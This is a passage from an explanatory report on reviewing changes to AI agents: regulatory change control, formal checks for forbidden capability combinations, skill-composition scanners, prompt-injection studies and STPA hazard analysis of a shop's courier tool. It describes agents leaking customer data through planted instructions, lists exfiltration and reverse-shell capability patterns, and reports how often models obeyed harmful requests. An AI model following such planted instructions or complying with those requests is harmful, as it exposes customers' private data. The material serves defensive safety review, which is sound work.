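
US federal agencies also follow SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Two of its controls cover this step, and the first is CM-3, configuration change control. According to CSF Tools' *CM-3*, which reproduces the text, an organisation must decide which types of change it controls, then review each proposed change of those types and approve or reject it with explicit consideration of security and privacy. Configuration change control covers changes to configuration settings and operating procedures, as well as unscheduled or unauthorised changes, according to NIST's discussion in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-3*. But the organisation still draws up the list of controlled changes, and if it lists servers and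 software but leaves out prompts, people can edit an agent's instructions without a CM-3 review.

The second control, CM-4, requires an organisation to analyse the security and privacy effects of a change before making it. NIST Mapper's *Impact Analyses (CM-4)* shows that it applies to low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, whereas CM-3 applies only to the latter two. An agency may therefore run a low-impact system without formal change control, but it must still analyse the effects of each change.

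NIST's notes on CM-4, which Open Security Architecture reproduces, describe a review close to the one the courier tool needs. Its steps include working out how a change might affect existing controls, whether those controls can still reduce the risks, and whether the system needs additional ones. An analyst following them would have to ask whether staff approval still covers everything the agent sends out. An addition to the control, in The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53 Rev 5 MODERATE CM-4(2)*, requires the organisation to verify after the change that the affected controls work as intended.

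### Legal thresholds

The law also distinguishes minor changes from those that need a new assessment, but most small changes to agents fall below its thresholds. In the European Union, the threshold is a "substantial modification". *Article 3* of the EU AI Act defines this as a change to a system already on the market or in service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with those requirements or modify the purpose for which the provider assessed it.

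CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains that a substantially modified system counts as a new one and needs a new conformity assessment. If someone other than the original provider made the modification, that party takes on the provider's duties.

This applies only to high-risk systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives examples such as software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan. A help desk for an online shop is not on the list, so none of the changes to the support agent would be a substantial modification. An interview agent such as Zara is more likely to be high-risk, if its maker offers it in the EU. Even without any technical change, the support agent would become high-risk if the shop started using it to rank job applicants, and the shop would become its provider.

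These duties have not started yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

Even in a high-risk system, many small changes will stay below the threshold because the provider planned for them or because they don't affect compliance. The boundary is still vague. CERRE suggests that official guidance cover added tools, revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and changes to human oversight, all of which can alter a system's risks. It also points out that general-purpose systems usually have no conformity assessment to serve as a baseline.

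The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of AI-based medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan, which describes the changes they expect to make, how they will test them and what effects the changes may have. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application for each. Any other change falls under the usual rules for modified devices. The plan resembles a standard change with tests attached, but it is available only for medical devices, so it does not cover most agents.

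A change planned in advance can still cause problems in other systems that rely on the one being changed. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one AI system estimates each patient's risk from surgery. A second uses the score to suggest doses of anaesthetic, and a third uses it to set the threshold for alarms on the ward. The maker of the first system recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, and it becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The scores now have a slightly different meaning, so the other two systems may receive inputs outside the range that their makers tested, and the alarms may get worse although nobody has changed the alarm system. Probably none of the three systems has undergone a substantial modification.

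The Commission's draft guidelines address part of this problem. According to Mondaq, they treat linked AI systems, including agents that coordinate their actions, as a single system for high-risk classification. The support agent would still fall outside the high-risk rules, but data-protection law would apply if the courier tool leaked a customer's address.

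## Checking the new configuration for forbidden combinations

The reviewer starts a full review of the courier tool by checking whether the changed agent would have all the capabilities in any combination on the shop's forbidden list. The configuration record shows most of the agent's capabilities, so software can do much of this work.

The reviewer has to work out everything that the agent's capabilities make possible, and then look for forbidden items in the result. A list of tools is not enough, because one capability can lead to another. For example, the courier tool is dangerous only because of the tracking page, which belongs to the courier and appears nowhere in the tool's code.

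### What a configuration makes possible

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a formal method for checking for forbidden combinations, on which Spera holds a provisional patent. The method uses a set of capabilities and a set of rules, each with inputs *S* and outputs *T*. A rule gives the agent every capability in *T* only if the agent already has every capability in *S*.

The closure of a set of capabilities *A*, written cl(*A*), is everything the agent can reach from *A*. To compute it, start with *A*, fire every rule whose inputs are all present, add the outputs, and repeat until nothing new appears. This always ends, because there are only so many capabilities to add. If *F* is the set of forbidden capabilities, the configuration is safe when the closure contains none of them:

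cl(*A*) ∩ *F* = ∅

Five capabilities matter for the courier tool:

- *t*: the agent takes in text from strangers.
- *r*: it reads private customer records.
- *n*: it posts free-text notes to the courier without approval.
- *p*: it puts text on the tracking page.
- *f*: it can reveal one customer's details to another.

Only *f* is forbidden, and there are two rules. The first, {*n*} → {*p*}, holds because the courier displays the notes. The second, {*t*, *r*, *p*} → {*f*}, holds because a stranger can ask for a record, the agent can fetch it, and the stranger can read the answer.

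Before the change, the agent has *t* and *r*. Neither rule fires, so the closure is {*t*, *r*} and the configuration is safe. The courier tool adds *n*. In the first round the agent gains *p*, and in the second it gains *f*, so the new configuration is unsafe.

The closure shows what could happen but not how likely it is. The model may well ignore the stranger's request, but the agent is still able to carry it out. Spera does not cover rules that fire only some of the time and leaves them to future research.

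### Two safe sets with an unsafe union

The proof that safe parts can form an unsafe whole needs only three capabilities, *u*₁, *u*₂ and *f*, where *f* is forbidden, and one rule, {*u*₁, *u*₂} → {*f*}.

- cl({*u*₁}) = {*u*₁}, because the rule also needs *u*₂. This set is safe.
- cl({*u*₂}) = {*u*₂}, because the rule also needs *u*₁. This set is safe too.
- cl({*u*₁, *u*₂}) = {*u*₁, *u*₂, *f*}, because the rule now fires. The union is unsafe.

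This proves that inspecting components separately, however carefully, cannot guarantee that the assembled agent is safe. Spera acknowledges that the effect is not new, since security researchers have studied combinations of privileges for decades. The paper's contribution is to state the effect for agents and build further results on it.

Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union only if some rule has two or more inputs. If every rule had a single input, any capability reachable from the union would trace back through a chain of rules to one starting capability. The original set containing that capability could have reached the same result alone, so the union of two safe sets would always be safe. The shop could then inspect its tools one by one.

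Steps with several inputs seem to be common in practice. Spera found them in 42.6% (95% confidence interval 39.4 to 45.8%) of 900 records of agents using tools, taken from two public benchmarks. Software identified many of these steps, and people checked a sample. The figure shows that tools often depend on each other jointly, but it doesn't measure how many of the combinations are dangerous. Most are probably harmless. For example, a travel agent may need both a flight and a hotel before it can issue an itinerary.

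When a configuration is unsafe, the reviewer can find which capabilities to restrict by leaving out each one in turn and recomputing the closure. For {*t*, *r*, *n*}, leaving out any one of the three makes the agent safe. A help desk needs both tickets and customer records, so the shop should put its conditions on the notes.

A minimal unsafe set is an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one member is removed. Spera classifies recognising one as coNP-complete, which would mean there is probably no fast method. This appears to be a mistake, because the test above needs only one closure for the whole set and one more for each member. Listing every minimal unsafe set is much harder, since their number can grow exponentially.

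### New tools and new connections

The courier tool adds a capability to the agent. Other changes add a rule, meaning a new connection between capabilities that already exist.

Suppose the shop adopted the courier tool when only the courier's drivers could see the notes. The agent would have *t*, *r* and *n*, but no rule would lead from *n* to *p*, so the configuration would be safe. A year later the courier redesigns its tracking page and shows the notes to customers. The shop's tools, permissions and instructions have not changed, but the rule {*n*} → {*p*} now exists.

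Spera gives a test for a new rule with inputs *S* and outputs *T*, when the agent was safe before:

1. If cl(*A*) lacks any capability in *S*, the rule can't fire. The closure stays the same and the agent remains safe.
2. If cl(*A*) contains all of *S*, add *T* to *A* and recompute the closure with the old rules. The agent remains safe only if cl(*A* ∪ *T*) contains nothing forbidden.

Step 2 needs only the old rules because the new rule's outputs are already in the set. The test therefore requires at most one extra closure computation, which takes time proportional to the size of the rule list.

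In the courier's case, *S* is {*n*}, and the agent has *n*. Adding *p* triggers the old rule {*t*, *r*, *p*} → {*f*}, and the agent fails the test.

A rule that doesn't fire when it is added can fire after a later change, so it should stay on the list. For example, if the courier redesigned its page before the shop adopted the tool, the agent would lack *n* and pass at step 1, but adopting the tool would then make the rule fire. When one change brings several rules, the reviewer should add them one at a time and keep each on the list, since one rule may supply the missing input of another.

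The test only works if someone learns of the new connection. The shop could ask the courier to report any change in who can read the notes, and could also check the tracking page from time to time.

### Removed safeguards and growing gains

In this model, every subset of a safe set of capabilities is also safe, because removing a capability can't trigger any new rules. That assumption is reasonable for tools but wrong for safeguards. If the reviewer entered "staff approve each reply" as a capability, removing the approval step would look harmless.

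The reviewer has to enter the removal of the gate as a new capability, "sends replies that nobody has approved". The model gives the right answer once it includes that capability and the rule that combining it with *t* and *r* leads to *f*. The removal of other safeguards has to be entered the same way. Switching off the logs, for example, becomes "acts without leaving a record".

Spera wrongly claims that the gain from a set of capabilities, which is the number of capabilities the set adds to the closure, is submodular. Submodularity means that a capability never adds more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. In the three-element example, starting from nothing, adding either *u*₁ or *u*₂ alone gives a gain of 1. Adding both gives a gain of 3, because *f* appears as well, but submodularity would allow at most 2.

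Spera uses this claim to guarantee that always choosing the capability with the largest immediate gain achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. That guarantee no longer holds, but the closure, the proof about unions and the update test don't rely on it.

A new tool can add more capabilities to an agent that already has other tools than to an empty one. In the example, *u*₂ adds one capability to an empty agent and two to an agent that already has *u*₁. The error matters because reviewers who believed that each new tool matters less than the last would have a convenient reason to give each change to a large agent less scrutiny.

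### A check for each new skill

*When Safe Skills Collide* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler automated check that runs whenever someone installs a skill. It labels each skill with up to eight capabilities and compares those capabilities with ten forbidden patterns.

| Pattern | Capabilities that complete it | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| Data exfiltration | Read files, send over the network | High |
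| Environment exfiltration | Read environment settings, send over the network | High |
| Credential theft | Access credentials, send over the network | Critical |
| Lethal trifecta | Access credentials, read files, send over the network | Critical |
| System reconnaissance | Read system information, send over the network | Medium |
| Privilege escalation | Read environment settings, start programs | High |
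| Persistent backdoor | Write files, start programs | High |
| Dropper | Send over the network, write files, start programs | Critical |
| Lateral movement | Access credentials, send over the network, start programs | Critical |
| Reverse shell | Accept network connections, start programs | Critical |

The main part of the check has six lines:

1. Combine the capabilities of all the installed skills into an old set.
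2. Add the new skill's capabilities to make a new set.
3. List every pattern that the new set completes and the old set did not.
4. If any listed pattern is critical, block the installation.
5. Otherwise, if the list contains anything, give a warning.
6. Otherwise, allow the installation.

In Spera's terms, each pattern is a rule with a forbidden output. No pattern leads to another, so the software needs only one round, which takes less than a millisecond. Because the check is this simple, it can't represent the tracking page, so it treats a note that only the courier reads the same as one that every customer can read.

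The same check works for the support agent's tools. The eight capabilities don't include reading a database, so the nearest label for both the ticket reader and the customer look-up is reading files. The draft tool writes files. The table shows the result of adding the courier tool to this agent, and to one that can also read the shop's stored passwords.

| Line | Support agent | Support agent that also reads stored passwords |
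|---|---|---|
| 1. Old set | Read files, write files | Read files, write files, access credentials |
| 2. New set | Adds sending over the network | Adds sending over the network |
| 3. Newly completed patterns | Data exfiltration | Data exfiltration, credential theft, lethal trifecta |
| 4. Any critical? | No | Yes, two: **block** |
| 5. Anything on the list? | Yes: **warn** | Not reached |

The check would have allowed the agent access to the stored passwords without a warning, because access to credentials and files is a forbidden combination only when the agent can also send data out.

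The check's result depends heavily on how the tools are labelled. The customer look-up already signs in to the database with a password. Wang and colleagues count a mail integration that merely signs in to an account as having credential access, and by that standard the look-up has it too. The check would then block the courier tool instead of giving a warning. A more useful standard for the shop is whether the model can read the password or pass it on. It can't do either if the surrounding software handles the sign-in.

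To help the reviewer understand a warning, a second part of the check pairs the new skill with each installed one and lists the patterns that the two complete only together. It also shows the text or code that each label is based on. For the courier tool, it would list the ticket reader and the customer look-up, both under data exfiltration. The look-up is the more worrying of the two. This part examines only pairs, so it can miss a pattern that needs three skills, even when the main part of the check blocks that pattern.

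### Combinations that are already in the baseline

Line 3 leaves out any pattern that the old set already completed. This saves staff from seeing the same warning at every change, but it means the main check never reports an accepted combination again.

Suppose the shop responds to the warning by restricting courier notes to five set phrases, then approves the tool. A month later, someone proposes a tool that emails free text to customers. The agent can already read files and send data over the network, so the new tool creates no new forbidden combination. The check therefore allows it, even though the restriction that made the courier tool acceptable doesn't apply to emails.

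The pairwise part would list the email tool and the customer look-up as a pair, which helps if someone reads the list after an installation. Neither part helps if an engineer restores free text to the courier notes, because the agent gains no new label and the engineer installs nothing.

If an agent acquired a dangerous combination before the organisation started using the check, the software also treats that combination as part of the old set and never reports it. Spera's condition avoids this gap because it applies to the whole closure every time, so an agent that can reach *f* fails whether or not the latest change was responsible.

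The shop can easily narrow the gap by running the check once with an empty old set, so that every existing combination appears. It can then record each combination it accepts, along with the safeguard that made it acceptable, and review that combination whenever a change affects the safeguard or adds another tool with one of the same capabilities.

### The lethal trifecta

The check's "lethal trifecta" is Willison's term for the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication in one agent. The last two are broader than they sound. Anyone can send an email, so a tool that reads email brings in untrusted content. A tool can send data out by loading an image from a web address or by giving the user a link to click.

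The pattern in the check combines credential access, file reading and sending data over the network. Credentials and files are both private data, and the network provides the communication. Wang and colleagues leave out untrusted content because they regard it as the way an attack arrives, not as a capability of a skill.

As a result, an agent that reads only what staff have written gets the same warning as one that reads strangers' tickets. The check can also miss the most important change. Suppose the support agent had started as an internal assistant that took requests from staff, and the shop had accepted the warning about the courier tool for that reason. If the shop later connects the agent to customers' tickets, the check classifies the connection as another tool that reads files and allows it, although strangers can now tell the agent what to fetch and where to put it.

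Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) includes untrusted content. Until models can reliably detect and refuse planted instructions, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not act on its own. A person has to approve its actions, or the organisation needs another reliable way to validate them.

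The support agent has A and B but not C, because staff approve its replies. Meta describes an email assistant set up the same way, with a person checking each draft. The courier tool would add C unless the shop restricts the notes or has someone approve them. Write access to customer records would also add C, because the agent could change the records. Willison's version would not clearly cover write access, because a thief could redirect another customer's parcel without any data leaving the shop.

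The rule applies to one session, so memory can weaken it. If the agent keeps notes between tickets, a stranger's text may reappear in a later session that otherwise contains nothing untrusted. The shop would have to treat those notes as untrusted input.

Meta warns that an agent that follows the rule can still fail, for example when a person approves a request without reading it. The rule also does little about ordinary mistakes, which happen without an attacker.

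For its own list, the shop could describe capabilities in terms of its customers and records. A few entries would cover the changes discussed so far:

| Combination | Decision |
|---|---|
| Strangers' text, private records, and free text that reaches outsiders without approval | Block |
| Strangers' text and unapproved edits to customer records | Limit edits to the customer whose ticket is open, and confirm them by email |
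| Stored passwords that the model can read, and any way to send text outside the shop | Block |

These entries only cover dangers that someone has already thought of, so the reviewer still has to search for others.

### How many pairs of skills are risky

Wang and colleagues also measured how often skills in combination complete one of the paper's patterns. They tried to download all 5,128 skills that their software had found on ClawHub, a public registry, and obtained 1,520. Their scanner searched each skill's description and code for words and commands that suggested any of the eight capabilities.

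Of the 1,520 skills, 869 completed at least one of the ten patterns by themselves. The other 651 did not, which is all that "individually safe" means here. Of the 211,575 possible pairs of these 651 skills, 47,075 (22.25%) completed at least one pattern together.

The scanner produced 78,878 hits, counting a pair once for each pattern it matched. Many were false alarms. For example, the scanner could label a skill as having credential access because its description said "no API keys needed". To estimate how many hits were real, the researchers examined 20 for each pattern, 200 in total.

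Two language models judged each of the 200 hits, and then a person made the final decision, accepting 39 as real risks. Data exfiltration is far more common than, say, a reverse shell, so the researchers weighted each pattern by its share of all hits. They estimated that 18.2% of all hits were real risks (95% confidence interval 11.3% to 27.4%).

The overall estimate of 18.2% depends a lot on data exfiltration, the pattern that accounts for 42.7% of the hits. Only 2 of its 20 sampled hits were real, and one more would have raised the estimate to about 20.3%.

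Multiplying 22.25% by 18.2% gives a projected 4.05% of pairs that are really risky, assuming that each pair's hits are either all real or all false. The true share could be lower if the real hits are concentrated in fewer pairs. It could also be higher, but not above 6.78% on the same estimate, because each risky pair must have at least one real hit.

Even 4% is a lot for an agent with many skills. Ten skills form 45 pairs, so ten skills picked at random from the 651 would contain about 1.8 risky pairs on average. People don't install skills at random, though, and the study did not cover which ones they install together.

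All these rates depend on a single human auditor, who saw both models' verdicts before deciding. The models agreed on 159 of the 200 hits, and the auditor upheld their shared verdict every time. The models may have been right in all 159 cases, or their agreement may have swayed the auditor. A second person who judged the hits without seeing the verdicts could have helped to show which.

The audit covered only flagged pairs, so nobody measured how many of the 164,500 unflagged pairs were risky. Wang and colleagues call the 22.25% a ceiling because their scanner tends to flag too many pairs. But the scanner may also have missed some capabilities, and it could not flag dangers outside the ten patterns.

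In *Detecting Insecure Compositions of Clean Agent Skills via Capability-Flow Graph Analysis*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) reduced false alarms by tracing whether data could pass from one skill to another through the agent. They analysed 13,598 ClawHub skills that had passed the registry's security review and found 612 risky chains of skills. When they tested these chains on three agent programs with the model GLM-5.1, 85.6% of the tests led to the harmful action, compared with 16.5% for combinations found by matching risk labels, a method close to the check above.

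Tracing may be this accurate because it misses many working combinations. Li and colleagues did not measure how many it missed, but they ran both methods on the same 1,062 popular skills. Matching produced 829,462 candidates and tracing produced 13. In a random sample of 500 matched candidates, 8 worked on the agent program where the fewest did. If that sample is typical, about 13,000 of the matched candidates work, roughly a thousand times as many as tracing proposed.

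The shop can use the broader check for an agent with four tools, since a person can dismiss the false alarms in a few minutes. Tracing is more useful for a registry with thousands of skills, where people can't examine hundreds of thousands of candidates by hand.

Scanning skills one at a time still had some use, since Cisco's single-skill scanner had rated at least one skill unsafe in 522 of the 612 chains. But in 84 chains it had rated every skill safe, so only examining the combination could have found them.

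### Whether the combination causes the harm

A risky pair of skills makes harm possible, but whether an agent causes it also depends on how the model responds. To test this, Wang and colleagues put a flagged pair of skills in models' instructions and asked them directly to download a program and run it. In nine trials per model, Haiku 4.5 issued commands for both steps every time, Opus 4.7 issued only the download command eight times and refused once, and Sonnet 4.6 refused every time.

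Haiku's result looks like evidence that the pair is dangerous. To test this, the researchers made the same request to six models from other companies and varied only the installed skills. No tools were running, so they judged the models' written replies.

| Skills installed | Replies that complied |
|---|---|
| None | 17 of 18 |
| One skill from the flagged pair | 12 of 18 |
| The other skill from the pair | 11 of 18 |
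| An unrelated pair | 12 of 18 |
| The flagged pair | 11 of 18 |

The models complied most often with no skills installed, and the flagged pair made no difference compared with an unrelated pair. So these trials don't support the claim that a dangerous combination makes a model more likely to do harm. They mostly measured how willing each model was to obey a bad request. The samples are small, and the control did not include Haiku, which might have behaved differently.

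The control doesn't contradict the more limited claim that the combination makes the harm possible. A model with no tools can agree to run a program, but it can't run one. Likewise, the courier leak requires the courier tool. Without it, a stranger who persuades the model still can't get anything onto the tracking page.

Li and colleagues tested this more directly. An agent that could both read and send email passed confidential figures to an outsider. When the researchers removed the sending skill and tried again, the agent refused and nothing leaked. They tested only one case, but they changed what the agent could do, whereas the control by Wang and colleagues measured only what models said they would do. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (Xie, Du and colleagues, 2026) also found that combined skills led to harm that was largely absent when each skill was tested alone.

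The two larger studies got different results on how well models resist instructions planted by an outsider. Such instructions worked in none of 27 attempts in one set of trials by Wang and colleagues, while the chains tested by Li and colleagues worked 79.2% of the time on average. Both studies included Sonnet 4.6, so the choice of models can't explain the whole difference. The shop should not assume that a model that resists one set of attacks will resist another.

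A model's refusals are a weak reason to accept a forbidden combination. If the shop does accept one for this reason, it should record the model version as part of the safeguard. Switching models adds no capability, so the install-time check would allow the switch even though the new model might comply with requests the old one refused.

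## Finding hazards that are on no list

A check against known combinations can stop the courier tool from showing a thief another customer's address, but it won't stop the agent from putting a delivery note on the wrong parcel by mistake, because that doesn't involve a forbidden combination. To find hazards like this, people have to work out how the changed agent could cause harm. Safety engineers have methods that make this search more systematic.

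The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a hazard that nobody is likely to have listed. A car rental company in Washington State fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. Drivers there often take ferries, which move cars whose engines are off. Although the device and the ferries both worked as intended, the cars disabled themselves on board, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived to remove them.

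### Hazard and operability studies

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, is the most common way to analyse the hazards of an industrial process, according to Primatech, a process-safety company. A team works through these steps:

1. Divide the plant into small parts, such as a single pipe or vessel.
2. State the design intent of each part, meaning what its designers want it to do.
3. Combine a guide word, such as "no" or "more", with a property, such as flow or pressure. Each combination describes a deviation from the intent, for example "more pressure".
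4. Look for possible causes of the deviation and work out its consequences.
5. List the safeguards that already exist and suggest others where they fall short.

The same steps work for a flow of data, such as the customer record that passes from the look-up tool to the model. The design intent is for the tool to return only the current details of the customer who wrote the ticket. The table applies six guide words, with pipe examples adapted from Projectmaterials' *What Is HAZOP?*.

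| Guide word | In a pipe | In the customer record |
|---|---|---|
| No | No flow | The tool finds no record, and the model makes up a phone number. |
| More | Too much flow | The tool returns every customer with the same surname. |
| As well as | Contamination | The record includes private remarks by staff. |
| Part of | A missing ingredient | The record omits a warning that a former partner must not learn the address. |
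| Other than | The wrong liquid | The record belongs to another customer with the same name. |
| Late | A delayed batch | The record shows an address from before the customer moved. |

Suppose the team looks at the private remarks, which reach the model because the database stores them in the same field as the delivery details. Before the change, a remark could have appeared only in a draft, where staff would probably have deleted it. With the courier tool, it could appear on the tracking page. The existing safeguard doesn't cover courier notes, so the team might recommend that the look-up tool return only the fields the agent needs.

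All six deviations can occur without an attacker, and the look-up tool itself is the same as before. The change under review matters because errors the tool already makes can now reach people outside the shop by a new route.

### System-theoretic process analysis

System-theoretic process analysis, or STPA, begins with the harms people want to prevent and works back to what could cause them. Leveson and Thomas divide it into four steps.

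**Losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome that the people affected would find unacceptable, such as an injury or a leak of private information. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss under the worst outside conditions. For example, a release of radioactive material from a nuclear plant is a hazard. The plant's engineers can control the release but not the wind, which also affects whether anyone is harmed.

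The analyst draws a diagram, called the **control structure**, of who or what directs each part of the system and what information comes back. A person or program that directs something is a controller. Its instructions are control actions, and the information it gets back is feedback.

**Unsafe control actions.** For each control action, the analyst looks for situations in which it would cause a hazard in one of four ways:

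- the controller does not take the action;
- the controller takes it;
- the controller takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order;
- the action stops too soon or lasts too long.

The description of an unsafe action has to include the situation, as in "the aircraft brakes during a normal take-off", because braking is not unsafe in itself. Leveson and Thomas say these four types are provably complete, meaning that any unsafe action fits one of them. An analyst can still overlook the situation that makes an action unsafe.

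**Causal scenarios.** Finally, the analyst explains how each unsafe action could come about, and how a safe action could fail to have its effect. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) gives the example of a spacecraft landing. The craft's legs vibrated as they unfolded, and the sensors registered this as a touchdown. The computer therefore switched off the engines in mid-air, and the craft crashed.

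### The courier tool under STPA

The shop can start with two losses: a customer's private details reach someone who should not have them (L1), and a parcel goes missing or arrives late (L2). Two hazards could lead to them:

- H1: a delivery note contains private details (L1).
- H2: a parcel's delivery instructions differ from what its buyer wants (L2).

In the control structure, staff direct the agent by editing its instructions, switching its tools on or off, and sending or deleting its drafts. The agent directs the courier's system by posting notes, and that system directs the driver. If the courier's system answers every note with only "accepted", the diagram already shows a problem. Staff receive no feedback about the notes, so a customer would probably be the first to notice a wrong one.

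Another problem is that the shop calls its purchase numbers "order numbers", and the courier calls its parcel numbers the same thing. The shop's order 20417 and the courier's order 20417 can therefore belong to different customers.

| Unsafe control action | Type | Hazard | How it could happen | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent posts another customer's address for the person who asked for it. | Taken | H1 | A stranger's ticket contains the request, and the model follows it. | Allow only five set phrases. |
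| The agent posts a note on the wrong customer's parcel. | Taken | H1, H2 | The model passes the shop's order number to a tool that expects the courier's. | Have software convert the number and compare postcodes before posting. |
| The agent posts a customer's private reason for a request. | Taken | H1 | She writes that she is in hospital until Friday, and the model copies this into the note. | Allow only five set phrases. |
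| The agent does not post an instruction that it has told the customer it posted. | Not taken | H2 | The courier's system is down, but the agent has already saved the reply. | Save the reply only after the courier accepts the note. |
| The agent posts an old instruction after a newer one. | Wrong order | H2 | A customer sends two tickets, and the agent handles the second one first. | Have software reject an instruction from an older ticket. |
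| Staff do not switch off the tool while it posts wrong notes. | Not taken | H1, H2 | Nobody at the shop sees the notes. | Give staff a daily list of notes beside the tickets they came from. |

The fourth type of unsafe action is missing because posting a note is a single act with no duration.

The shop needs the postcode check as well as the restriction to set phrases, which earlier seemed enough to make the tool acceptable. The restriction would prevent the leaked address and the note about the hospital. But "leave with a neighbour" is a set phrase, and on the wrong parcel it could still send someone's order to a neighbour who keeps it. Staff approval might not help either, because the note would look correct to anyone who saw only the text and the number.

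Leveson and Thomas tell analysts to list unsafe actions even when a safeguard already exists, since the safeguard may fail. The list also helps a shop that keeps changing its agent. It would include "the agent saves a draft containing another customer's address", even though staff read every draft. If someone later proposes sending simple replies without approval, the reviewer can see what the approval step was preventing.

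### From hazards to rules on data flow

Once the shop knows about a hazard, it needs a safeguard that works even when the model makes a mistake. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes using a version of STPA to write rules that software outside the model enforces.

The paper's example is an agent that resolves clashes in a user's calendar. It can list events, change events and send email. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, although nobody has attacked it, reveals the appointment in an email to the user's colleagues.

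To derive the rules, the analyst lists everyone the agent affects and what each of them values, then defines a loss for each value. The user values privacy, so a leak is a loss. Colleagues value timely communication, so hearing late about a change is also a loss. The analyst then asks which behaviour could cause each loss, and writes requirements to address the losses that matter enough. Doshi and colleagues write two requirements: emails must leave out private information unless the user authorises it, and the agent must promptly tell attendees about any change.

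A model could interpret either requirement in several ways, so the analyst turns them into rules that software can check:

- An event's details are private to anyone who is not attending it, and so is any information derived from them. An email must not contain data that is private to its recipient.
- After each change to an event, the agent's next step must be to send one email to every attendee.

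The privacy rule stops the details of a medical appointment from going to the colleagues because they aren't attending it. The software doesn't have to recognise that the appointment is sensitive.

Software can enforce such rules in four ways, which the shop could apply to its courier tool as follows:

- Block a flow, such as customer records into free-text notes.
- Require a step, such as comparing postcodes before each note.
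- Allow a flow without asking anyone, such as a set phrase on an order whose postcode matches.
- Ask a person to confirm anything uncertain, such as a note with a gate code in it.

Software can apply the rules only if it has a record of which data is private and which tools can send it out. Doshi and colleagues therefore propose that every tool server carry labels for its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and how far its outputs can be trusted. This is practical for tools the shop builds itself, but the courier would label its own tool and may not think of the tracking page as a public destination.

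It is also hard to follow data through a model. Once the model reads a customer record, that record can influence everything the model writes afterwards. Software that treats all of that output as private will block harmless notes, but if it estimates which parts the record influenced, it may miss a leak. Doshi and colleagues suggest hiding unrelated details from the model before it writes the email, which avoids part of the problem.

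The rules can also conflict. One cautious option in the paper would block all email after the agent has listed the user's events. But an agent that has to list events to find a scheduling clash could then never send the emails that the other rule requires.

So far, Doshi and colleagues have tested the idea only in a formal model of the calendar agent. They wrote the model in Alloy, a language for describing systems in logic, and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found sequences that leaked private data without the rules, but found none once the rules were added. The agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants under the rules. This shows that the rules are consistent and block the leak in the model, provided that the labels are correct, but not that they work with a real agent. They still plan to build the software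 that would intercept real tool calls, and to measure how many risky interactions the method covers and how often it interrupts users.

### Rules for a whole chain of tools

Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues have built software that evaluates all the tools in a session together. Their July 2026 paper from Microsoft, *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies*, cites a study in which 302 of 365 confirmed vulnerabilities in agent applications required more than one tool.

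Each tool has a policy that states, among other things, the most sensitive data it handles, whether it sends data out and which parts of the network it may run in. Sensitivity has four levels: public, internal, confidential and restricted. Before a session starts, the software combines the policies and keeps the strictest value of each. If *C*ᵢ is the level of tool *i*, the level of the whole chain is

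*C* = max(*C*₁, …, *C*ₙ).

The software rejects any chain that reaches the confidential level and includes a tool that sends data out. It would reject a chain that combines the customer look-up with the courier tool, because the look-up is confidential and the courier tool sends data out.

In the default mode, the software also rejects a chain if any tool has a lower level than the chain as a whole. The alternative, taint mode, drops this condition but still keeps sensitive data away from tools that send data out.

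Schneider and colleagues tried both modes on 16 policies covering 32 tools. The default mode rejected 95 of the 120 possible pairs of policies (79.2%) and 535 of the 560 triples (95.5%). Taint mode rejected 51 pairs (42.5%) and 339 triples (60.5%).

In the default mode, 91 of the 95 rejected pairs failed simply because their levels differed, so the rejection rate depends on how the researchers assigned the levels. They did not test whether the rejected chains could cause harm or whether the accepted ones were safe, so these figures don't show that most combinations of tools are dangerous.

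The rates suggest that the rules would be hard to work with. Twenty-two of the tools imitate those of a coding agent. The default mode would not let such an agent read files and keep a to-do list in the same session, because the first is confidential and the second internal. Taint mode would allow that pair, but would not let the agent both read files and search the web. Schneider and colleagues recommend splitting the work into shorter chains, which helps only if later sessions can't read what earlier ones saved.

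They argue that strictness is justified because the organisation can notice a wrongly blocked task and correct the policy, but can't undo a leak. This is reasonable for medical records. The shop, however, would lose the set phrases as well as the free text, because the software checks the sensitivity of the session, not the content of the note. The rules of Doshi and colleagues could include an exception for the phrases.

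Reviewing a chain of tools as a whole can reveal conflicts that checking each pair would miss. Suppose one tool may run in network zones A and B, another in B and C, and a third in A and C. Any two of them can run in the same zone, but all three can't.

Adding a tool can only make the combined policy stricter, so Schneider and colleagues conclude that a reviewer need only assess what the new tool contributes, without auditing the whole chain again. This is safe only for hazards that the policies describe. For example, no policy field records that two tools use the same order number differently, so a reviewer who relied on the software would miss the risk of a parcel going to the wrong place.

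A second part of the software runs during the session and tracks the most sensitive data the agent has actually read. In one example, an agent reads public documents and then employees' salaries. When it tries to upload a file to the cloud, the software blocks the upload and ends the session. Schneider and colleagues illustrate this part with three scenarios but don't measure how often it would stop harmful or legitimate work.

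### Several agents

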